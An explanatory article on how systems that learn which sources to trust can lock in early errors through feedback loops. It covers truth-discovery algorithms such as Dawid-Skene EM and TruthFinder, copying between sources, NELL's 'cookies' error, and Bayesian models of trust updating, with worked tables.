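# Self-reinforcing source credibility: how systems that learn which sources to trust can lock in early errors

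## What it means for trust in a source to reinforce itself

Source credibility reinforces itself when a system's trust in a source helps produce the evidence for that trust. Search engines, programs that merge databases, online reputation systems and language models that answer from web pages all have to judge which sources to trust, and most of the time they have no correct answers to check against. Instead they use indirect signs, such as whether other sources agree with a source, link to it or cite it, or whether its claims fit what the system has already accepted. These signs are often good, but the system's own earlier judgements can influence them, so an early mistake can produce signs that seem to confirm it.

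A small example from *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows the mechanism. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A is right about everyone. Source C is wrong about three people, and D and E copied their lists from C, with E adding one error of its own.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Winner of a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
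| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin (wrong) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington (wrong) |
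| Share matching the winners | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Share actually correct | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

A program that has no information about who copied from whom gives each source one vote. The copied answers win, and three of the five employers come out wrong. The program then scores each source by the share of its answers that match the winners, and repeats the vote with those scores as weights. (Real systems use subtler formulas.) Source A gets only 0.4, because it gave the correct answer in the three cases where the winner was wrong, while C and D get a perfect 1.0. The wrong answer on DeWitt, which won the first vote 3 to 2, wins the second 2.8 to 0.6. A third round changes nothing, because the same answers win and produce the same scores. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Dong and colleagues write that rating C and D as the most accurate "further strengthens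 the wrong information they provide".

Dong and colleagues also ran an algorithm on the same table that looks for sources with suspiciously similar errors and discounts the likely copies. It got all five employers right and estimated A's accuracy at 0.97 and C's at 0.40.

### The basic terms

A *source* is whatever a system attributes a claim to, such as a website, a journal, a person, a database or another AI system. A *claim* is a single statement that can be right or wrong, such as "DeWitt works at Microsoft Research". A source's *reliability* is the share of its claims that are correct, shown in the bottom row of the table. *Ground truth* means correct answers that someone knows independently of the sources being judged. It is usually missing, and without it nobody can fill in that row. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), a review of programs that resolve conflicts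 between sources, notes that labelled truths are hard to collect and that most methods therefore do without them.

A *trust score* is the system's estimate of a source's reliability, or the weight it gives that source. Sometimes it is an explicit number. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a design for AI agents that write to a common memory, scores each agent in each subject area by dividing its correct outcomes by its total outcomes. New agents start at 0.5. For high-stakes decisions, the design uses a cautious lower bound instead, so an agent with three correct outcomes out of three scores about 0.44 rather than 1.0. *MiniRep* (2026) describes platforms that compute AI agents' reputations from their behaviour and from feedback, and considers what happens when reputation determines an agent's influence on a collective decision. In other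 systems the trust score is implicit. For example, a language model has one if it regularly favours one kind of source when two sources conflict.

*Copying* covers any dependence that makes sources share errors, whether or not anyone was dishonest. Examples include plagiarism, quotation, newspapers running the same agency story, and two databases built from one faulty survey. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. The system uses trust scores to pick the documents, and the model uses them again to weigh the documents against each other.

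### Three loops

A *feedback loop* here means a process in which a trust score influences the evidence the system uses to compute the next score. This can happen in three places, and each needs a different repair.

The employer example illustrates the **estimation loop**, in which the data stay fixed while the program repeatedly computes scores from accepted answers and accepted answers from scores. Li and colleagues describe this circular process as the general principle of their field. It often works well because good sources tend to agree with one another, but it goes wrong when the initial agreement comes from copying.

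A much larger system had a similar problem in 2010. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, read web pages continuously to build up a store of facts. It started with ten to fifteen examples of each category, learned the phrases that surround them, and used those phrases to find more examples. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) trace one error in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. NELL had correctly classified "cookies" as a baked good. From web text about browsers, it then learned to associate the phrase "X are enabled in" with baked goods. The phrase led NELL to "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a computer. A separate component, which judges words by their form, scored anything ending in "cookies" highly, so NELL added "persistent cookies" to its store as a baked good.

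Here the source is a text pattern, which NELL trusted because it fitted NELL's existing beliefs. The second component had also trained on those beliefs, so its agreement was a form of copying and much weaker evidence than it seemed. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a short profile of the project, describes a "domino effect" of mistakes in the category. Over 67 days the estimated share of correct facts among new additions fell from 90% to 71% and then 57%. The loop doesn't explain the whole decline, because NELL learned the easy facts first, as Carlson and colleagues point out. They also say that NELL's mistakes led it to learn further mistakes, but their figures don't separate the two causes.

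In the **selection loop**, scores decide which sources the system consults at all. NELL did this to a small extent, since one of its components searched the web using samples of facts NELL had already accepted. Clearer examples come from outside the study of sources. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, observe that a lending algorithm learns about repayment only from people who received loans, and that a predictive policing algorithm records crime only where police patrol. Similarly, a system that stops reading a low-scoring website never sees the claims that would have raised its score. The system does keep reading an overrated source, so a later check might catch that error.

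Pagan and colleagues also note that this loop does not exist if the new data arrive regardless of what the system decided. That suggests a remedy called *exploration*, which means deliberately consulting sources with low or uncertain scores to learn about them. However, Li and colleagues report that consulting more sources takes more money and computing time, and that adding bad ones can make the results worse.

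In the **publication loop**, a system's scores change what sources outside it write, link to or copy. A website that ranks high gets more readers, and some of them quote it or link to it. Those quotations and links can then count as new support for the website, for instance in a ranking such as Google's PageRank, which treats links as votes. Similarly, a borrower whom a bank rates as risky pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

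*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes part of this loop mathematically for people who consult a language model. Its model has *N* participants (one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people), all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement, and the adviser pools everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, even though it includes their own earlier opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, and the adviser includes the overweighted opinion in its next broadcast.

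Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser's. Each round trip between the adviser and the group multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and the measurements determine what the group believes. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. In the simulations, runs with the product at 0.9 converged on the truth, and all fifteen runs at 1.1 converged on something false. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the product above 1.

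That threshold is alarmingly low, but it depends on the model's assumption that nobody ever notices the echo. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from people as counteracting forces. The trust weights also stay constant in their main model, so only the belief gets locked in. In a full publication loop, the weights would rise too.

### Two tests for lock-in

From here on, *lock-in* means that a wrong trust score persists even though the available sources contain enough correct evidence to overturn it. (Qiu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any set of ideas or values that becomes dominant and stays so.) Two tests help to detect lock-in in the narrower sense.

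**One test is to restart the system from a different starting point, with the same sources, and compare the results.** Suppose the employer program begins with full trust in A and none in anyone else. It accepts A's five answers. Rescoring then gives A 1.0, B 0.6, C and D 0.4 and E 0.2, which match the true reliabilities. The correct employers for DeWitt and Halevy now win by 1.6 to 1.0. Carey's correct employer ties with a wrong one at 1.0 each, and if the program keeps its earlier answer in a tie, it produces the same correct solution again. The same table and rule therefore have two fixed points, and the starting weights determine which one the program reaches. This is *path dependence*: the final result depends on where the system began, or on the order in which the evidence arrived. The correct solution is the less stable of the two, because if Carey's tie is broken the other way, the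 program returns to the copiers' answers one vote later.

Equal starting weights don't avoid the problem, because they aren't neutral. Li and colleagues note that most methods start this way and so may end up relying on the majority. They cite a task in which 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of eighteen systems.

**One test is to add correct evidence and see whether the score recovers.** Suppose a sixth source joins while the program is in its wrong state, and this source is independent, right about all five people, and given a full vote of 1.0. DeWitt's correct employer still loses, by 1.6 to 2.8, and the new source's score drops to 0.4. Three such sources joining together would overturn all three errors. If they join one at a time, and the program scores each before the next joins, it takes five. After the fourth, all three errors remain, though a fresh start with the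 same nine sources would get everything right on the first vote. Any result from this test therefore has to be reported with the amount of evidence added and the order in which it was added.

The 2010 version of NELL would have failed the second test by design. It never demoted a belief after promoting it from a candidate, and it could not add a phrase to a category that excluded one the phrase was already in. Reading more about browsers therefore could not have moved the cookies out of the wrong category. People had to do that, and according to Carnegie Mellon University, the team began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct.

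### What can look like lock-in

A good source that becomes popular deserves its lead, and should gain it again if the process is restarted. This is hard to check outside an experiment because events happen only once, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same process eight times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They gave 14,341 participants a list of 48 unknown songs to play and download. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices, and their downloads served as the measure of a song's quality. The rest were divided among eight separate worlds, each starting with no downloads, where they could see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

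Songs' success varied from world to world, and varied more when the page ranked songs by popularity. But the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Songs are not true or false, so the experiment applies to sources only by analogy. Still, it shows that a lead can be partly deserved and partly accidental, since some success carried over from world to world and the rest depended on which listeners happened to come first.

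Other errors correct themselves, but slowly. *Leading the Herd astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in all that inverted the true popularity of songs and showed the false figures to new listeners. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a reason an early lead may fade. Many people follow the crowd, but if enough of them choose what is best regardless of popularity, their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same. Such a process is easy to mistake for lock-in when it is only halfway through, so the second test needs time as well as evidence.

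A system can be biased without a feedback loop. Li and colleagues give the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest, where the most frequent answer was 29,035 feet and the correct one, from Wikipedia, was 29,029. A plain majority vote gets this wrong every time, but it does not give less weight to the pages that disagreed, so each further correct page counts in full. A trust score set by hand, as in the RAG system of *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), can also be wrong, but it stays the same until somebody edits it.

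Loops can add to an existing bias. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition that works worse for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so the next version learns mostly from native speakers. They also find that some loops reduce bias. Restarting a system will not expose an error that every starting point shares. All the runs may agree on a wrong answer, and only ground truth can show whether they have.

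## Working out reliability from agreement between sources

In computer science, truth discovery means working out, from conflicting claims alone, which claims are true and which sources are reliable. It deliberately uses the estimation loop. Most methods follow the procedure in the employer example, and the survey by Li and colleagues sets it out in general form. Each source starts with a weight, usually the same for all. The method takes a weighted vote on each question, reweights each source by how well it matches the winning answers, and repeats both steps until the answers or the weights stop changing.

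Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when sources make their mistakes independently. A birthplace has one right answer and many wrong ones, so such sources will agree on the truth more often than on any particular error. A source that often gives the winning answer is therefore probably reliable and should get more weight, which can be enough for its answer to win even when no other source agrees. In a small example from the survey, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians, and two of them give Kenya as Barack Obama's. The third has the best record on the other five politicians, so its answer, Hawaii, wins after reweighting.

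All of this depends on the mistakes being separate.

### One table, two stable solutions

Suppose five sources answer ten yes/no questions. A, B and C copy one another and are wrong on questions 1 to 4. D is wrong only on question 9, and E only on question 10. Each source's weight is 2*w* − 1, where *w* is the share of its answers that match the accepted ones. A source that always matches gets a weight of 1, and one that matches half the time, as coin flips would on average, gets 0. A source that matches less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts towards the opposite answer.

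| Questions | A, B and C | D | E | Winner if all start at 1 | Winner if D and E start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | wrong | right | right | wrong, 3 to 2 | right, 4 to 3 |
| 5 to 8 | right | right | right | right, 5 to 0 | right, 7 to 0 |
| 9 | right | wrong | right | right, 4 to 1 | right, 5 to 2 |
| 10 | right | right | wrong | right, 4 to 1 | right, 5 to 2 |
| New weight, all starting at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
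| New weight, D and E starting at 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |

With equal weights, the copiers win the first four questions by 3 to 2. The accepted answers are now exactly A's list, so A, B and C match on all ten questions and keep their weight of 1. D differs from the accepted answers on the four questions the copiers got wrong and on question 9, so it matches on only five of the ten and its weight falls to 0. E's weight also falls to 0. In every later round the copiers win the first four questions by 3 to 0, and D and E, the two best sources, stay at a weight of 0.

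If D and E start with a weight of 2 each and the others with 1, all ten answers are correct. A, B and C then each match the answers on six questions and get a weight of 0.2, while D and E each match on nine and get 0.8. In the next vote, the correct answers to the first four questions win by 1.6 to 0.6, so this is also a fixed point, and each source's share of matches equals its true reliability. Any start that gives D and E each more than 1.5 times the weight of each other source leads to this fixed point.

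The wrong solution is even harder to correct than in the employer example. If independent, fully correct sources join one at a time, each starts with a full vote that then drops to 0.2, and the errors persist until the twelfth source arrives. If the system started again from equal weights, two such sources would be enough.

Even a program that began with every source's true reliability would choose the wrong answers if enough sources carried them. If nine sources carried A's list instead of three, their weights of 0.2 each would add up to 1.8, against a combined 1.6 for D and E.

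### Dawid-Skene and TruthFinder

The best-known statistical version of the loop comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The paper deals with patient records, which contain measurement errors and often have no "true" response to check against. Its model gives each source its own error rates, where πᵢ(*c* | *t*) is the chance that source *i* answers *c* when the truth is *t*. A doctor who diagnoses too readily therefore has different error rates from one who misses cases, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The model also assumes that, for a given truth, one source's error doesn't make another's more likely.

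The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates the truths and the error rates by alternating two steps:

- **E-step.** For each question *j*, compute the probability qⱼ(*t*) that *t* is the true answer. In the basic version it is proportional to the product, over all sources, of πᵢ(xᵢⱼ | *t*), where xᵢⱼ is the answer source *i* gave.
- **M-step.** Re-estimate each source's error rates as if those probabilities were fractional counts. The new πᵢ(*c* | *t*) is the sum of qⱼ(*t*) over the questions where source *i* answered *c*, divided by the sum of qⱼ(*t*) over all the questions it answered.

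With two possible answers and a single accuracy *p* for each source, the E-step becomes easy to follow. Each source multiplies the odds of its own answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 1.5 for an accuracy of 0.6. On question 1 in the table, the true accuracies therefore give D and E's answer odds of 81 to 3.375, or 24 to 1. The M-step then gives D credit for 96% of a correct answer. (The weight 2*w* − 1 in the example is a simplification of the same thing, since the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) is nearly proportional to 2*p* − 1 when *p* is close to one half.)

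Each round of EM raises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed answers. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure way" to the maximum. But the likelihood may have several peaks, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the algorithm can stop at different points depending on where it starts. Such a point is a local optimum if its likelihood is higher than at all nearby points but not the highest overall.

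*Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) introduced TruthFinder, which applies the loop to websites. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) gives TruthFinder's formulas in a comparison of twelve methods. If two websites with trust scores of 0.8 support a value and err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. TruthFinder takes the negative logarithm of this product, σ = −Σ ln(1 − *T*), where *T* is each supporter's trust score. It then adds a fraction of the scores of similar values, so that a list naming two of a book's three authors lends some support to the full list. The confidence in a value is 1/(1 + e^(−γσ)), and a website's new trust score is the average confidence of the values it provides.

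The constant γ is meant to compensate for websites that are not really independent. The two websites in the example give a confidence of 0.96 at γ = 1 and only 0.58 at γ = 0.1, the setting Waguih and Berti-Équille chose. But γ lowers the confidence in every value by the same formula, so the order of the values stays the same, and a copied answer that ranked first before the correction still ranks first afterwards. When Waguih and Berti-Équille varied γ between 0.2 and 0.8 on a collection of booksellers' author lists, precision barely changed. Klintberg (2020) describes how Fairhair.ai, a Meltwater project, uses TruthFinder commercially to merge thousands of data points from dozens of sources.

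### What agreement can identify

Agreement alone can show how accurate sources are, and for yes/no questions the argument is short. Let *c* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that a source is right. Then *c* is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let the agreement score *m* of two sources be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

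Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement score is twice that probability minus one, which simplifies to

m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = c₁c₂.

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. A third source adds m₁₃ = c₁c₃ and m₂₃ = c₂c₃, and as long as m₂₃ isn't zero, the three equations together give

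c₁² = m₁₂m₁₃ / m₂₃.

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two sources then agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The agreement scores are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² = 0.64. This makes c₁ either 0.8 or −0.8, which means the first source is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

More data on how often sources agree cannot show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Sources with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same pattern of agreement as sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if every true answer were reversed. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) extends the three-source result to any number of independent sources. It puts the covariances of all pairs of sources in a matrix. Each off-diagonal entry is, up to a common factor,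 the product of two numbers, one for each source in the pair. The matrix's leading eigenvector recovers these numbers and so ranks the sources, but it also leaves the overall sign undetermined. Methods that start from such an eigenvector, or from related matrix calculations, are called *spectral*.

Copying between sources is a worse problem than the undetermined sign. If sources 1 and 2 are identical, then m₁₂ = 1 and m₁₃ = m₂₃, so the formula gives c₁² = c₂² = 1 and both look perfect, whatever their accuracy. For the third source, c₃² = m₁₃², so its estimated quality is just its agreement with the pair.

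For yes/no questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate each source's accuracy from the two other sources that agree or disagree with each other most strongly. In the five-source table, the two sources used for A are B and C, and A's estimated accuracy is 1. The two used for D are copiers. D agrees with each of them on five questions out of ten, so its agreement score is 0 and its estimated accuracy is 0.5. These estimates are exactly the scores at the wrong fixed point, and the calculation produces them before any iteration begins.

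Searching harder for the highest likelihood would not help either, because the wrong accuracies have a higher likelihood than the true ones. In the simplified Dawid-Skene model, the answers in the table are more than 100,000 times as probable if A, B and C are perfect and D and E are guessing as they are under the true accuracies. The model assumes the three matching lists were produced independently, and independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6 would almost never match on all ten questions. Correcting the error takes other information, such as evidence of copying or a few answers known from outside these sources.

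### When better-than-chance sources are enough

The usual way to choose between a set of estimated answers and its exact opposite is to assume that the sources are better than chance. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse yes/no questions with independent workers and one accuracy per worker. Under further conditions on the data and the starting point, their version of EM gets close either to the true answers or to the same answers with every yes and no swapped. To choose between the two, the workers' *average* accuracy only needs to exceed one half by a small margin, which shrinks as the data grow.

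Individual workers may be much worse than chance. In Gao and Zhou's error bound, one measure of a worker's value is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that the worker is right. This gives the same value for a worker who is right 90% of the time and one who is wrong 90% of the time. Once the algorithm has recognised that the second worker is usually wrong, it can reverse that worker's answers. Gao and Zhou also construct a crowd made up mostly of random guessers, in which a majority vote does not converge on the truth however many workers join, while the error of the Dawid-Skene method falls exponentially. They add that a majority vote is more robust than the Dawid-Skene method when the model's assumptions are false.

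For questions with more than two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues need a similar condition. They divide the workers into three groups, and in each group, workers must on average be more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

The assumption doesn't help against copying. All five sources in the table are better than chance, with an average accuracy of 0.72. The wrong solution satisfies the assumption by a wider margin than the right one, because its estimated accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.8.

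Working out reliability from agreement also fails when most sources are wrong. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated 50 sources answering up to 1,000 questions, with 80% of the sources always wrong and 20% always right. When there were few different answers to each question, most methods did worse than random guessing, with precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) between 0.1 and 0.4. They improved as the number of different answers grew. The way the wrong votes split explains much of this. If the wrong 80% split evenly among five or more wrong answers, each gets at most 16% of the votes and the correct answer wins with 20%, but on a yes/no question all the wrong sources give the same answer, which wins with 80%.

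Agreement is therefore a better guide on open-ended questions, but only if several sources give the true answer. In the survey's case of eighteen systems that extracted facts from text, most true responses came from only one or two systems. When only one system gives a true answer, agreement can't distinguish it from a system that has made a mistake no other system made. A method that starts from equal weights will tend to rate systems as less reliable for finding true answers that the others missed. Li and colleagues conclude that tasks of this kind need a better starting point, and mention three that researchers have tried: a small set of labelled answers, a trusted external source, and the similarity among the systems themselves.

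### How much the starting point matters

Waguih and Berti-Équille varied TruthFinder's initial trust score, which was the same for every source, from 0 to 0.99 and found no significant change in precision on the booksellers' data. The common starting value generally made no difference for most of the other methods either. This offers limited reassurance, because changing a common starting value doesn't change the sources' weights relative to one another, and those relative weights determine the outcome in the five-source table. Starting every source there at 0.5 instead of 1 also changes nothing, because the copiers win the same votes.

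Gao and Zhou point out that EM can also get stuck, because an estimated accuracy that reaches 0 or 1 stays there. An accuracy of 1 makes the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) infinite, so the algorithm treats all the source's answers as certain and gives it a perfect score again. Simplified Dawid-Skene, started from a majority vote on the five-source table, gives A an accuracy of 1 in its first M-step. After that, no finite number of dissenting sources could outvote A unless one of them also had an accuracy of 1. Gao and Zhou's remedy is to keep every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. This lets the algorithm respond to new evidence, though three copiers at 0.99 would still outvote D and E.

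Sources with few claims are especially likely to get extreme scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data*, studied six collections of facts published on the web in a standard machine-readable format. Most sources had only one to ten claims that conflicted with others. A source with a single claim looks perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, depending on one vote. Dropping such sources would have removed most of the data, so Liu and colleagues kept them and pulled their scores towards a prior estimate derived from the links between sources.

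Zhang and colleagues prove that a good start can remove the problem of local optima. Their method makes a rough spectral estimate of each worker's error rates and then runs EM. With enough workers and questions, and if the independence and better-than-chance conditions hold, one round of EM is enough to reach nearly the best possible error rate. They compared this start with a plain majority vote on five sets of answers from paid online workers. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels.

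| Task | Items | Majority vote alone | EM from a majority vote | EM from a spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Relevance of search results | 2,665 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

EM beat the majority vote every time, and its starting point made little difference. The largest gap between starting points, on the bird data, was about one item out of 108. Most of the improvement came from the iteration itself. Some rival methods that relied on matrix calculations or other shortcuts did badly, and one had an error rate of 49% on the sentence task, about the same as random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those methods make idealised assumptions that the real data don't meet.

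The starting point matters more when some sources act together. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 sources, 33 of which formed a "cartel" that aimed for its own set of answers, unrelated to the truth. Over 3,000 runs, EM started from a majority vote sometimes settled on a local optimum with rather low accuracy, while EM started from their spectral method was more robust. With a cartel of 20, the spectral method was still nearly perfect, but a majority vote was far less accurate, with or without EM afterwards. On each of 17 real data sets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the sources, the spectral start gave a median accuracy at least as high as the majority start.

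This protection fails once the cartel is large enough. Parisi and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the spectral method gives no weight to a cartel whose answers are unrelated to the truth, provided the independent sources' values of *c*² add up to more than the cartel's. For cartel members, *c* measures how closely they follow the shared answer key, so a perfect copier contributes 1. An independent source with an accuracy of 0.7 contributes only 0.16, so it takes more than six such sources to offset one perfect copier. If the independent sources are mediocre, a fairly small group of copiers can determine the method's results.

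### Results on real data

The fault in the five-source table also occurs in real data. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected flight times and gates from 38 websites and share data from 55. They compared a plain vote with fifteen methods that estimate source reliability. They ran each of the fifteen twice, once normally and once with source scores measured against their reference answers. The table shows the precision of the plain vote and four of the methods on one day's data.

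| Method | Flights, own scores | Flights, measured scores | Shares, own scores | Shares, measured scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 0.864 | – | 0.908 | – |
| TruthFinder | 0.793 | 0.957 | 0.911 | 0.923 |
| 3-Estimates (also estimates how hard each claim is) | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| AccuPr (counts a vote for one value against the others) | 0.868 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| PopAccu (allows for popular wrong values) | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.892 | 0.909 |

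On the flight data, eleven of the fifteen methods did worse than the plain vote when they had to estimate reliability themselves, but all fifteen did better with the measured scores. Li, Dong and colleagues traced the difference to copying. Sixteen of the 38 websites fell into five groups with practically identical data, and the two largest groups had average accuracies of only 0.71 and 0.53. The methods rated websites that supplied the copied values as accurate and those with the true values as less accurate. When the researchers kept just one website from each group, the plain vote's score rose to 0.927.

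This comes close to demonstrating lock-in. The flight data contained enough correct evidence for TruthFinder to reach 0.957, but with its own scores it reached only 0.793. However, the second run kept the measured scores fixed and did not iterate, so the experiment doesn't show whether TruthFinder would have stayed near the better solution if it had started there and then updated its scores. The measured scores also came from the same reference answers used in the evaluation, which makes them look a little better than they are.

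The share data also had copying, but mainly among accurate sources. Eleven websites took their figures from a single data company and were 92% accurate, so trusting them did little harm. Copying can inflate trust scores without causing many wrong answers, as long as the original source is accurate.

Adding sources sometimes made the results worse. When Li, Dong and colleagues added flight websites in order of quality and coverage, most methods performed best with the first nine, then got sharply worse as low-quality sites that copied from others were added. No weighting of the sources could correct every error. The researchers examined twenty mistakes made by the best method on the flight data. Exact reliability scores would have fixed ten of them, and correct information about copying would have fixed two more. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sources gave the wrong value.

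In Waguih and Berti-Équille's comparison on five real data sets, the best method for each set beat a majority vote by an average of only 3.2 percentage points of precision, with a standard deviation of 7.0. Even that overstates the gain to expect in practice, because it relies on choosing the best method for each set after seeing the results. TruthFinder did worse than the vote on three of the five sets. The best method on the booksellers' data had a perfect precision of 1 but a specificity of 0, meaning it failed to reject any false claim.

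Results like these also depend on the answer keys. Waguih and Berti-Équille object that the keys usually cover less than a tenth of the data. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) used synthetic data with keys of varying coverage to show that sparse keys bias comparisons between methods. For the share prices, Li, Dong and colleagues could not observe the true values directly, so they made the key by taking a vote among five popular financial websites, which were also among the sources being judged. A method could therefore raise its measured precision by agreeing with those five sites, even when they were wrong.

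## Judging sources by what one already believes

Someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat will probably think less of the stranger and hardly change their view of the Earth. Truth discovery compares sources with one another, but people also compare sources with what they already believe. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this belief-based updating and contrasts it with outcome-based updating, in which trust depends on how things turned out, as when a birth confirms a pregnancy test. Outcomes often come late or never, so people rely on their beliefs instead. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that they do, with findings that what a message says affects how people see its source, as well as the other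 way round.

Existing beliefs work well for judging a source if they are right more often than chance and their errors are independent of the source's errors. The errors are not independent when the beliefs came from that source, or when the learner and the source share a bias.

### Updating on the claim and the source together

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable as two unknowns, and update both at once. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one affirms the claim with some fixed probability whether or not it is true. The trust score is the probability that the source is reliable.

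Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, each source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable sources endorse the claim half the time. Several independent sources then endorse it, one after another.

| Sources that have said yes | Belief in the claim | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

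The first yes lowers trust in the source that gave it, because a reliable source would say yes to such an unlikely claim only 10% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. But trust in that source gradually recovers as other sources also say yes, and by the fourth yes it is higher than at the start. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports this model, as participants also began by lowering their trust in a source that vouched for something unlikely.

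This kind of updating can therefore revise an earlier judgment of a source, which a system needs to do to escape an early error. The learner has to remember how the claim and the source depend on each other, so that if the claim is true, the first source was probably reliable. The number of combinations to track grows quickly. Ten claims that are each true or false and ten sources that are each reliable or unreliable have more than a million possible combinations.

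Even exact Bayesian updating favours sources that agree with the learner. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, analyse a person who gives weight τ to a source's own account of its evidence and 1 − τ to an alternative account. If the source's account makes the message very improbable, the person shifts weight to the alternative. For example, an email from a work acquaintance asking for money may make the recipient suspect a scam. Noor and Yang show that this produces a form of confirmation bias even when the person applies Bayes' rule correctly, so preferring sources that agree with one's beliefs isn't by itself a sign of bad reasoning.

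### The two-step shortcut

A cheaper method stores one number for the belief and a separate estimate for the source, and updates each using the current value of the other. The philosopher Erik Olsson's influential model of trust works this way. Let *p* be the current belief in the claim and *e* the source's expected reliability. After a yes, the new belief is

ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

The model also gives a weight to each possible reliability *x*. After a source says yes, the model multiplies each weight by *xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*), the chance that a source of reliability *x* would say yes given the current belief *p*. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

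Suppose a source is right 80% of the time if it is reliable and 50% of the time if it isn't. The system's belief in a claim and its trust in the source both start at 0.5, and the source reports on that claim three times.

| Report | Belief, shortcut | Trust, shortcut | Belief, exact | Trust, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| Yes | 0.775 | 0.541 | 0.754 | 0.576 |
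| No | 0.637 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.390 |

After the first report, both methods give a belief of 0.65, but the exact method also records that the belief should be 0.8 if the source is reliable and 0.5 if it isn't. The shortcut keeps only the average. When the second report arrives, the shortcut checks the source against 0.65 as though that number were independent knowledge, even though it came from the source's first report. The first report therefore counts twice, as evidence about the claim and as part of the standard for judging the source.

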